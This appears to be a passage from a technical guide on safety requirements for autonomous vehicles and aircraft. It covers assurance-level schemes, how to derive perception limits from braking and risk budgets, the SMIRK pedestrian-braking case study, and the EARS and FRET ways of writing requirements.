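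### How different industries set the level

Once engineers know what could go wrong, they decide how much rigour the work needs. Aviation, general industry, road transport and drone operations use different schemes to decide this.

**Civil aviation** starts from the worst effect a failure could have. The main guidance for aircraft and systems is SAE's ARP4754B, published in 2023, which Europe issues as ED-79B. (The July 2026 version of SACE still cites the previous edition, ARP4754A, from 2010.) DO-178C, from 2011, covers the software. It sets objectives for each level and requires someone other than the author to check some of them:

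| Worst effect of a failure | DAL | DO-178C objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a small number of passengers or cabin crew | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major: much heavier crew workload, possibly with injuries | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor: slightly heavier workload or some discomfort | D | 26 | 2 |
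| No effect on safety | E | 0 | 0 |

The choice of assurance level does not depend on how likely the failure is. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick, but they have no comparable way to estimate how often a design mistake will cause a failure.

The aircraft's design can lower the assurance level required for individual parts. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent functions, ARP4754B allows a team to develop both at level B, or one at A and the other at a level no lower than C. The functions have to be different enough to make a shared requirements error unlikely. Two computers from different suppliers do not meet this condition if both follow the same mistaken rule.

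**General industry** uses IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010. It starts from the amount by which a safety function must reduce a risk. Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without protection, and its owner can tolerate one overflow every 5,000 years. The protection has to reduce the frequency by a factor of 500, which calls for SIL 2:

| SIL | Required risk reduction |
|---|---|
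| 1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

These values apply to functions that are seldom needed. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standard sets limits on dangerous failures per hour.

Drone operators use a level called SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level), which comes from a risk assessment method called SORA. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, maintains SORA and updated it to version 2.5 in 2024. The operator scores the risk to people on the ground, which depends mainly on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. A separate class, from a to d, describes the risk of meeting other aircraft. Both ratings account for measures that reduce the risk.

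| Ground risk score | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

An operation with a score above 7 falls outside the scheme and needs certification more like that of a conventional aircraft. SAIL grades a whole operation, including its crew and procedures, so the same drone can have a higher level over a town than over farmland.

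### The ASIL table and the missing driver

ISO 26262, now in its 2018 edition, combines three ratings:

- **Severity** runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
- **Exposure** describes how common the situation is in which the failure would be dangerous. E4 means more than 10% of operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, E2 means less than 1%, and E1 is for very rare situations.
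- **Controllability** describes how likely the driver or other people involved are to avoid the harm. In C1, at least 99% of them can usually do so, in C2 at least 90%, and in C3 fewer than 90%.

For S3, the table gives:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management and means that ordinary good practice is enough. Each step down in severity also lowers the result by one level, until it reaches QM.

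Suppose a malfunction could make the shuttle move off while people are boarding. Someone could fall under a wheel, so severity is S3. A person with one foot on the step can do little to avoid this, so controllability is C3. The shuttle takes 12 minutes to drive its loop and spends a minute at each of two stops. Boarding takes up 2 of every 14 minutes, or 14%, so exposure is E4. Together, these three ratings give ASIL D.

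If the operator shortens each stop to 30 seconds, boarding takes 1 minute in 13, or about 8%. The exposure rating falls to E3, which lowers the result to ASIL C, even though just as many people board and they have to hurry.

Analysts can avoid this odd result because ISO 26262 also lets them rate exposure by how often a situation arises. Passengers board on nearly every trip, so boarding is rated E4 however long the stop lasts. Duration suits a random fault that can hurt someone only if it occurs during boarding, but frequency is better for a fault that is already present before the situation arises. Mistakes in requirements, such as a rule that ignores straps, are already present and can cause harm at any stop.

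Removing the driver affects controllability most. On an ordinary bus, a driver might notice the person in the doorway and brake. If at least 99% of drivers would do so in time, the hazard is rated C1, which gives ASIL B. If only 90% would, it is rated C2, which gives ASIL C. Without a driver, the team has to show that somebody else would prevent the harm, or rate the hazard C3. A passenger might press an emergency button, but the team would need evidence that at least nine in ten would do so quickly enough. A remote operator looking after ten shuttles is an even less convincing substitute. Removing the driver can therefore raise the same malfunction from ASIL B to ASIL D.

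### What a higher level asks of the requirements

Under ARP4754B, a team developing a function at level A or B must have someone other than the author validate its requirements for correctness and completeness. The team must also justify its assumptions and explain any requirements that arose from design choices. The requirements that arose from design choices go back to the safety engineers, because a design choice can create a new hazard.

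DO-178C requires developers to trace software requirements back to system requirements at every level from D upwards. At levels A to C, they must also trace the detailed requirements and the code. They derive tests from the requirements, using both normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as values outside the expected range.

They then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, a test may be missing, or the code may do something that no requirement mentions. This is an effective way to find code without a requirement, but it cannot find a missing requirement, because the code for it was never written. Code was missing in many of the aerospace incidents that Prokop studied.

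A wrong requirement can therefore pass through the most rigorous process. Suppose a team develops the rule "move off only when the switch reports a gap of less than 5 mm" at ASIL D. Its engineers can trace the rule to the code, test it at 4.9 and 5.1 mm, and show that a sticking switch will not defeat it. The shuttle will still drag a passenger who is caught in a gap of less than 5 mm. Independent validation makes an objection more likely, but only if the reviewer knows how doors trap people. A second software engineer who reads the same documents may well approve the rule.

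### Learned components

Most of these checks work only if developers can write down what the software should do and find the code that does it. For a learned component, they cannot do either completely. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can identify the ones that implement "detect a child in the doorway". Code coverage is also of very little use, because processing a single image can run nearly every line of the code that does the arithmetic.

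The training data then act as part of the specification, although people may not label them consistently. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their labels matched. Pedestrians may be easier to label, but someone still has to decide whether to count a person who is on a scooter or half hidden behind a door.

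Shahbeigi and Hawkins also identify a gap in York's own guidance. SACE does not cover requirements for individual components, and leaves those for machine-learned components to a companion guide, AMLAS. Neither guide explains in detail how to write those requirements or judge whether they are adequate. Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour partial specifications, which state the properties developers can define, backed up by monitoring in use. The specification should also reflect the situation, since missing a speed limit sign matters less on an empty highway than on a busy one.

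Teams often avoid this problem by assigning the highest level to a conventional component instead of the learned one. ISO 26262 allows a team to divide an ASIL D requirement between independent elements, for instance by developing one at D and the other at QM. A learned component could decide when to leave the stop, while a simple, conventional monitor cuts power to the wheels if anything pulls on the door. This works because the monitor can detect the danger directly, without relying on the learned component. It works much less well when the cameras miss a pedestrian, because the monitor would need to detect the pedestrian itself, probably with another learned component. Hawkins and colleagues warn that the limits a monitor should check are hard to define, and note that copies of the same component share its blind spots.

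The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been cautious about machine learning. In its 2024 guidance, it said it expected to limit applications with learned parts at levels A and B. It also ruled out using the surrounding design to justify a lower level for items within such systems. In November 2025 it published its first proposal for detailed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, for comment. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA left more autonomous systems for later.

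The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been jointly preparing a development process, ED-324/ARP6983, for aviation products that use machine learning. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. Its first edition is meant for models trained on labelled data and frozen before use, so it would not cover an aircraft that continues to learn in service.

### The UN regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and show that their vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must monitor it in service and equip it to record safety data. The regulation sets these requirements instead of using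 a table of assurance levels.

The manufacturer makes its argument in a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an authority reviews the safety case and can examine whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover the conditions it should have foreseen. An earlier EU regulation, available on EUR-Lex, already asked for documents showing that a system was free of unreasonable safety risks.

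The requirements on driving are broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, quotes the rule that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". If the system cannot avoid a collision, it must aim to make the collision less severe. The draft set no numerical performance limits, so a manufacturer still has to work out how its shuttle should behave with a strap in the door, and the auditors have to notice if it has not done so.

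Basic definitions were still under discussion a month before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reproduces the report of a May meeting at which an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours that a vehicle might meet, but some experts asked whether the change would require the vehicle to respond to insects. They agreed to return to the question in July. A developer with horses near its route can't wait for a final answer before setting its safety requirements.

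The forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements. Countries that apply the regulation under the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer with approval in one can sell the vehicle in the others. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide whether and how to put the rules into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, says that a country that cannot adopt the rules is expected to notify the forum and explain why. Sidley is almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations. US vehicle standards must be specific and objective, whereas applying this text requires judging an argument.

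Reports differ on when the regulation takes effect. UN News gave a date about a month after the vote, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that an official of the forum's working party expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object to a new regulation.

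## Turning quality constraints into numbers

When a rule requires only that a vehicle not cause a collision, the developer must decide at what distance the vehicle must detect a pedestrian, how quickly it must react and how often it may fail. Words such as "promptly" and "reliably" are too vague for designers to build to or testers to measure. The team needs numbers and a reason for each one, because somebody will later ask whether a cheaper sensor or a slower computer would be good enough.

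### Working backwards from the decision

It is tempting to start with the best sensor available and write down what it can do. Pinto starts from the decisions instead. An autonomous system has no direct access to the world, so it acts on an internal picture of it. He writes W for the set of possible states of the world and W′ for the set of possible internal estimates. Perception sets up a relation between the two:

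R_SA ⊆ W × W′

SA stands for situational assessment. A pair (w, w′) belongs to the relation if the system might hold the estimate w′ when the world is in state w. One estimate usually corresponds to many states. "Pedestrian on the kerb, 30 metres ahead" could describe someone at 29 metres or at 31, watching the traffic or looking at a phone. As in the four-variable model, the estimate is good enough if the same decision would be acceptable in all of those states. Pinto concludes that the estimate need only be accurate enough for good decisions, so engineers should derive the requirements on perception from the decisions that use it.

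The effect of a position error can depend on its direction. If an autonomous bus overestimates the distance to a pedestrian by half a metre, it brakes slightly late, but a sideways error of the same size may make it treat a pedestrian standing in the road as being on the kerb. A single requirement such as "position within 50 cm" could therefore be needlessly strict along the road and too loose across it.

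Pinto organises decisions around capabilities, which are actions, such as following a path or stopping before an obstacle, that the system can perform under certain conditions. The system has to know whether those conditions hold and whether the capability is working, which determines what it must perceive. To stop for a pedestrian, a bus needs to know the pedestrian's position and movement, its own speed and the grip of the road. It needs to know whether the pedestrian is carrying an umbrella only if the umbrella makes the pedestrian harder to detect.

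### From stopping distance to detection range

Take a driverless bus travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian who is standing in its path. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The bus needs 0.5 seconds between the moment the pedestrian becomes detectable and the moment the brakes take full effect, and it should stop 5 metres short. With v for speed, t for the delay, b for the braking rate and m for the margin, the distance at which detection must happen is

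d = vt + v²/2b + m

| Braking rate | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Margin | Detection distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 6.9 m | 16.1 m | 5 m | about 28 m |
| 4 m/s² | 6.9 m | 24.1 m | 5 m | about 36 m |

The choice of braking rate depends partly on passenger safety. Gentler braking is less likely to throw a standing passenger to the floor, but the bus then has to detect pedestrians 8 metres farther away. A perception team that receives only the figure "28 metres" cannot tell that it depends on the braking rate, and may not hear when someone lowers that rate.

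The delay also has to cover several jobs. One possible division is:

| Stage | Time allowed | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: take an image and find the pedestrian in it | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| Deciding: choose to brake | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| Acting: build up full braking force | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |

Teams can trade between the rows. If a better detector needs another 0.1 seconds, the bus must either detect pedestrians 1.4 metres further away or save the time elsewhere, perhaps with faster-acting brakes.

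These limits must hold on the slowest occasion as well as on average. Pinto describes how engineers of conventional control systems estimate each task's worst-case execution time, W, and compare it with the period T at which the task repeats. The load on the processor is

U = W₁/T₁ + W₂/T₂ + …

If the processor always runs the task with the nearest deadline, then in the simplest case no task misses its deadline as long as the load, U, is at most 1. Suppose detection takes up to 50 milliseconds in every 100, planning takes 20 in every 100, and a safety monitor takes 10 in every 50. The load is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9, which is within the limit. If detection can take 65 milliseconds, the load rises to 1.05 and the guarantee no longer holds. Pinto says that engineers keep the load much lower than 1 in practice. He also warns that for some tasks in autonomous systems, such as optimisation, the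 worst-case running time is hard to find or too pessimistic to be useful.

### From a risk budget to a miss rate

Suppose the hazard analysis allows the bus one dangerous miss in 10 million hours of driving, where a dangerous miss means failing to detect a pedestrian in its path in time to stop. If the bus encounters two such pedestrians an hour, it will encounter 20 million in that time, so it may miss at most 1 in 20 million.

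This gives the whole budget to perception. If the brakes and the planning software need half of it, the allowed rate falls to 2.5 in 100 million. The result also depends on the estimate of two encounters an hour. Outside a school there may be fifty an hour, and the same detector would use up the budget 25 times as fast.

Developers usually measure a detector's miss rate per image rather than per encounter. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images and has five images in which to detect them before the bus reaches the 28-metre point. If the misses are independent, it misses the pedestrian in all five images in 0.1⁵ of encounters, or 1 in 100,000. If whatever hides the pedestrian in one image also hides them in the other four, it does so in up to 1 in 10 encounters. These estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000, and even the lower one is 200 times the budget.

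If misses were independent from one image to the next, a miss rate as high as about 3.5% per image would meet the requirement. But a pedestrian missed in one image because of dark clothing at dusk will probably be missed in the next, a tenth of a second later. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is undetectable throughout the approach, that alone makes the failure rate 2,000 times what the requirement allows, however well the detector does with everyone else. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise against assuming that failures are independent and recommend estimating the correlation from experiments where possible.

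Extra chances to detect the pedestrian also take time. At ten images a second, five images span 0.4 seconds, in which the bus travels 5.6 metres, so the first image must show the pedestrian clearly at about 34 metres. Most developers cannot test the final figure directly, because 95% confidence in a rate below 5 in 100 million would require about 60 million encounters without a dangerous miss, or 30 million hours of driving.

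### Dividing a limit among several systems

Pinto works through a harder example of dividing a requirement, in which an uncrewed aircraft lands at a vertiport, a landing site for air taxis. The landing function can tolerate a position error above a set limit with a small probability of at most β. The localisation function guarantees an error within that limit with a probability of at least α. The two functions are compatible if 1 − α ≤ β.

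He then divides localisation among several suppliers, each with a contract stating what it needs and what it delivers. Onboard satellite navigation gives a good position where there are few obstacles. A ground station works in cluttered surroundings, but only within a certain range. A radio link carries the ground station's estimate to the aircraft, and onboard software chooses which estimate to use.

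Checking these contracts against the original guarantee shows that neither covers an aircraft in cluttered surroundings beyond the ground station's range. Making either source more accurate within its own conditions would not close this gap. Pinto closes it by requiring the area beyond that range to be free of clutter. Someone then has to keep the area clear, for instance by objecting to a proposed crane under the approach path.

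For simplicity, he assumes that the link and the selection software are perfect. A real project would have to give them a share of the error budget too. If the landing function can tolerate a bad position in 1 of every 10,000 approaches, but the link delivers an outdated position in 1 of every 1,000, the aircraft exceeds the limit even with a flawless ground station.

The aircraft also needs a way to check that its position estimate is good enough. If a fault can make large errors more common without being detected, the aircraft cannot rely on its position even when nothing is wrong, because it cannot distinguish the two situations. The division therefore has to include a requirement to detect the fault.

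*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes a related tool for road vehicles, the capability graph. Engineers use it to break a safety requirement into parts, attach a measure to each part and assign the parts to the vehicle's functions, which also makes them easier to monitor on the road.

### Limits for a learned component

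For a learned component, the division must produce quantities measurable on test data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the companion guide to SACE, calls for two kinds of requirement. Performance requirements set numerical limits, such as identifying people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements cover variation in the input, such as identifying a person whatever their pose. AMLAS warns against generic measures because some errors do more harm than others. For example, a car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than one that misreads it as 30 mph.

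The most detailed public example is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that Swedish researchers and companies built in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out its complete safety case. The simulated car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second learned component, the "safety cage", then rejects images that look too different from the training data, so that the car does not brake for objects such as traffic cones.

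Some of SMIRK's limits follow from the braking decision. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements. The team asked for only ten images a second because a faster rate would hardly shorten the total braking distance.

The team instead took the central accuracy figure, 93%, from the worked example in AMLAS, then confirmed by experiment that SMIRK could reach it. That makes the target realistic, but nobody derived it from the number of pedestrians the car may hit. In their templates for safety arguments, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) ask for a separate justification that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid.

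Few developers could do better at present. Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI safety in road vehicles, starts from system-level requirements but gives no specific method for connecting them to the performance of a learned component.

Engineers who had not worked on the model tested SMIRK on simulated figures that it had never encountered:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
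|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections as a share of all images, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The team concluded that the detector and safety cage together met every requirement, but the last row passes only because the test used a looser limit than the written requirement. That requirement is success in 99% of sequences, and the combined system succeeded in 97.7%.

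The first row shows how easily a measure can differ from what its name suggests. The requirement is for accuracy in identifying pedestrians, but the test divided correct detections by all images, including those with no pedestrians. Even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96.3%. If the team had added more images of empty road, the score could have dropped below 93% without the detector missing anyone.

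SMIRK's figures also show how strongly misses coincide. The detector alone missed about 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about three of the 152,395 five-image sequences would have contained two or more of them, but 201 did. One likely reason is that the detector did badly with people who were partly outside the picture, missing 165 of them in only 1,031 images, and a person at the edge of one image is often still there in the next. The safety cage makes this worse by design, because it keeps rejecting an object it has already rejected.

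In 25 full simulations with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and hit them at almost full speed. The detector had met its requirement, but the pedestrian had appeared too close for the car to stop.

### Requirements on the data

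AMLAS also asks for requirements on the training data. It sorts them under four headings, which SMIRK's team filled in as follows:

| Heading | Question | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the data match the place and equipment of use? | The camera position must match the one on the car |
| Completeness | Do they cover the range of conditions? | Pedestrians from 10 to 100 m away, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h |
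| Balance | Is each group present in the right proportion? | Fair representation by gender and age |
| Accuracy | Are the labels right? | The box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any direction |

As with operating conditions, there are soon too many combinations to cover. AMLAS gives the example of a sign reader with 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. According to AMLAS, most projects will leave gaps, but the team should find them and explain why they do no harm.

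Balance is a different problem because the team has to choose what to balance the data against. Shares of the population, of accidents and of deaths are all defensible reference points, but each leads to a different detector. Adult men make up 39% of Sweden's population but 57% of the pedestrians killed in collisions with vehicles. Children and young people up to 19 make up 23% of the population, 27% of the pedestrians in accidents and 12% of those killed. SMIRK's team started from the death figures and then raised the share of women for fairness, ending with 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children.

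SMIRK's completeness requirement was that the data include images of every type of pedestrian in the operating domain, including children and road workers. The full dataset met this requirement. But the team had divided the eight simulated figures among training, internal testing and final verification, so that it could test the detector on figures that weren't in the training images. The training images showed two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, but no children or road workers.

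In the verification results, adding the safety cage produced 2,762 more misses over all distances. Misses of the road worker accounted for 2,546 of these. The published counts imply that the detector missed the road worker 8 to 9% of the time within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit, although the average miss rate of 3.2% is well below it. The paper's more detailed analysis covers children, whom the detector missed more often overall, but nearly always beyond 80 metres.

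This result comes from one computer-drawn figure, so it is weak evidence about real road workers, and SMIRK braked promptly in all four full simulations that included the figure. Still, a braking system should obviously protect people who work in the road. SMIRK's robustness requirement, that it identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", should have covered this figure, but it contained no number, so no test could show that SMIRK had failed it. Applying the 7% limit to each type of pedestrian separately would have exposed the problem.

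### Why practitioners find this hard

SMIRK's team controlled everything in its simulated world, but developers who collect images on real roads have a harder job. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty, based on interviews with ten practitioners and researchers. Six described a lack of requirements on the variety of data, or of a criterion for when a data set is complete. Their teams had instructions to collect images "under varying weather conditions", but nobody had said how much rain, snow or darkness that meant. One interviewee asked whether a good measure of variety exists at all.

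Five interviewees said that the safety standards they used gave them little suitable guidance. ISO 26262 sets acceptable failure rates for hardware, but for software it prescribes a development process instead. A learned detector is software that fails at a measurable rate, so it fits neither treatment. Heyn and colleagues also heard that the design domain can depend on whatever data are available, rather than determining which data to collect. This can be legitimate, as with a tumour detector limited to patients of certain ages, but someone still has to check that the smaller domain is useful.

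Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 people about the instructions given to workers who label driving images. Some said that instructions cannot be both short enough to follow and detailed enough to cover rare cases. They mentioned uncertainty about whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, for example. If half the labellers decide that he does not, the detector learns from contradictory examples, and accuracy figures will not show the problem because the test labels contain the same contradictions. One interviewee said that correcting labelling errors caused by cost-cutting was three times as expensive as labelling properly from the start. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a structured way to write labelling instructions.

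The numbers also go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 people in the car industry and research. They describe teams that retrain a model or change a sensor without updating the accuracy thresholds, time limits and tests that depend on it, and they call the resulting backlog "requirements debt". Recording how each number was derived makes it easier to update, because anyone who has the formula for the bus's detection distance can recalculate it when the brakes change.

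These three interview studies have overlapping authors or institutions, all with ties to Gothenburg, and they draw heavily on the Swedish car industry. They are good evidence that the problems exist but weaker evidence of how common they are elsewhere. None measured how much a better specification improves a detector.

### People as the yardstick

When a team cannot derive a limit from a risk budget, it can start from how well people do the same job. AMLAS gives the example of software that screens X-rays for cancer. The acceptable rates of missed tumours and false alarms should reflect how well human experts perform and how much checking follows. The two limits should differ if a doctor reviews only the images that the software flags, because a false alarm then takes up a few minutes of the doctor's time, while a missed tumour may stay missed.

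Human performance is a less reliable reference than it looks. AMLAS cites a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors, in relative terms, after researchers improved the standard they measured it against. They had first taken the majority vote of three specialists as the correct answer, then had the same specialists settle their disagreements instead. A requirement to be "as accurate as a specialist" therefore has to state how many specialists there are and how they reach a verdict.

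As with the comparison between a shuttle and careful drivers, equal totals can consist of different errors. If a detector misses as many people as drivers do, but mostly road workers, it has shifted danger onto that group.

### Missed pedestrians against false braking

A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the developers choose the score above which the vehicle reacts. If they lower it, the vehicle misses fewer people but brakes unnecessarily more often. SMIRK's developers chose a threshold of 0.448 because it met the limit on false detections in the development data. The detector still exceeded that limit on unfamiliar figures, so it needed the safety cage. The cage cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. A practitioner interviewed by Heyn and colleagues had described the same effect, saying that a second opinion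 improves safety coverage but lowers the rate of correct detections.

SMIRK's limits allow misses at 70 times the rate of false detections because the team rated false braking as much harder to control in its hazard analysis. SMIRK assists a human driver, who can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can do nothing about a sudden stop it causes. A driverless bus has no driver to brake after a miss, so its developer could not simply copy SMIRK's limits.

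It does not follow that a driverless bus should brake at the slightest doubt. Suppose, again for illustration, that its developers can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Dangerous misses | False emergency stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious about braking | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Quick to brake | 1 in 20 million hours | 1 in 100 hours |

Over 20 million hours, the second setting prevents one dangerous miss and causes 180,000 more false stops. If one in 10,000 of those stops seriously injures a standing passenger, the second setting causes 18 serious injuries. Most people would probably prefer the first setting, but the answer changes if every passenger has a seat belt, or if the bus can slow gently in response to a doubtful detection. Looking for a third option like these is often more productive than arguing about the threshold.

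False detections on a test set are also a poor guide to false stops on the road. Most of the false detections that remained after SMIRK's safety cage was applied were of distant children. The detector had found them, but the boxes it drew overlapped too little with the correct ones to count as correct. Braking for these children would have been right. Tightening the limit on false detections might have made the detector worse at finding children.

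When a machine takes over from a driver or a doctor, somebody has to interpret vague limits in advance. AMLAS assigns this work jointly to domain experts and machine learning developers. They are the right people to work out which settings are possible and the drawbacks of each. They are less well placed to choose between the settings, because the choice shifts risk between pedestrians and passengers, who have no part in making it. If nobody makes the choice openly, it falls to the engineer who sets the threshold. A better arrangement is for the developers to present a table like the one above to whoever is accountable for the whole service, with the operator, the regulator and representatives of both pedestrians and passengers able to object.

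## Writing requirements so that they can be checked

Once the people accountable for a service have agreed on a number, someone has to write it down so that designers, testers and suppliers all read it the same way. The writer can use free text, a structured sentence with fixed keywords, or a formula in logic. Most requirements start as free text, which anyone can write or object to.

A requirement written in free text can be ambiguous without its writer noticing. For example, slides from NASA include a requirement that an autopilot change from "transition" to "standby" when the pilot is in control. The presenters ask whether such rules apply whenever the condition holds or only when it becomes true. Suppose the pilot takes control and the autopilot enters "transition" a second later. The autopilot must then go to "standby" under the first reading, but need not under the second.

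| Form | Who can read it | What it helps to find | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Everyone | Disagreement about the purpose | Missing conditions and timing |
| Structured sentence | Nearly everyone | A missing trigger, or a fault with no response | Vague words, and clashes between sentences |
| Logic | Specialists | Clashes, and the exact timing | What the variables refer to in the world |

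### EARS

The best-known structured form is EARS, which Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2009), in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, developed at Rolls-Royce while extracting requirements for engine controls from European certification rules. Every EARS sentence has the same order: any preconditions, any trigger, the name of the system, "shall", and the response. Keywords mark five types:

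| Type | Keyword | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | None | The control system shall prevent engine overspeed. |
| Event | When | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the control system shall switch it on. |
| State | While | While the aircraft is in flight, the control system shall keep fuel flow above a set minimum. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If … then | If the measured airspeed is faulty, then the control system shall use a modelled value. |
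| Optional feature | Where | Where the engine has overspeed protection, the control system shall test it before departure. |

Unwanted behaviour has its own keywords because, in the Rolls-Royce team's experience, it was a major source of omissions. The keywords also help reviewers, because a document with forty "when" sentences and no "if" sentences was probably written without considering faults.

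Writers can combine the keywords, as in this paraphrase of one of the team's examples: while the aircraft is on the ground, when the crew commands reverse thrust, the control system shall let the reversers deploy. The sentence is well formed but does not define "on the ground", so an engineer could implement it with the same load switches that delayed the reversers at Warsaw.

In a trial, Mavin and colleagues rewrote 36 requirements from the certification rules as 47 shorter ones, reducing the average length from 37 words to 26. They counted eight kinds of problem before and after. Five disappeared, and ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness became much rarer. The sample was small, they did the counting themselves, and they warn that they had no evidence of having found all the missing requirements.

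Two of the rewritten sentences show problems that the templates don't prevent. One forbids "unacceptable" oscillations in thrust, so somebody still has to define how large an oscillation is acceptable. The other no longer means the same as the original rule, which limited what could happen when a fault caused a switch between control modes, between channels, or from the primary system to the backup. The new sentence covers any change of "operational mode", whether or not a fault caused it, and a reader could argue that a switch of channel does not count. The team included Rolls-Royce's expert on these rules, so this may be what the regulators meant, but someone who sees only the new sentence cannot tell that anything changed.

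### One sentence from English to logic

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) translates structured sentences into logic. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used it on the requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. One of these reads: "Upon loss of user tracking, the robot shall stop its motion." In FRETISH, the tool's restricted form of English, it becomes:

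> Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

A FRETISH sentence has up to seven fields, of which only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory:

| Field | In this sentence | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Left out | Limits the requirement to certain modes; without it, the requirement always applies |
| Condition | Upon loss_of_user_tracking | Triggers the requirement |
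| Component | Robot | States which part must comply |
| Shall | shall | Marks the sentence as a requirement |
| Probability | Left out | Sets how likely the timed response must be |
| Timing | immediately | States when the response must hold |
| Response | satisfy motion_stopped | States what must be true |

From these fields FRET generates a formula in linear temporal logic, which treats a run of the system as a sequence of separate moments. Write L for "the robot has lost track of the user" and M for "the robot is still":

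G((¬L ∧ X L) → X M) ∧ (L → M)

- ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".
- X means "at the next moment".
- G means "at this moment and at every later one".

The part that begins with G covers a loss of tracking during the run. If the robot is tracking the user at one moment and has lost track at the next, it must be stationary at that next moment. The part after the last ∧ covers a run that starts with tracking already lost.

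The English sentence leaves open how long the robot must stay still. The formula settles the question, though perhaps not as its writer intended, because it requires stillness only at the moment when tracking fails. This run satisfies it:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the robot lost track of the user? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the robot still? | No | Yes | No | No |

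The robot pauses, then moves again without knowing where the user is. This requirement allows that run, though others in the set may rule it out. Replacing "upon" with "whenever" gives the shorter formula G(L → M), which requires the robot to stay still while it cannot track the user.

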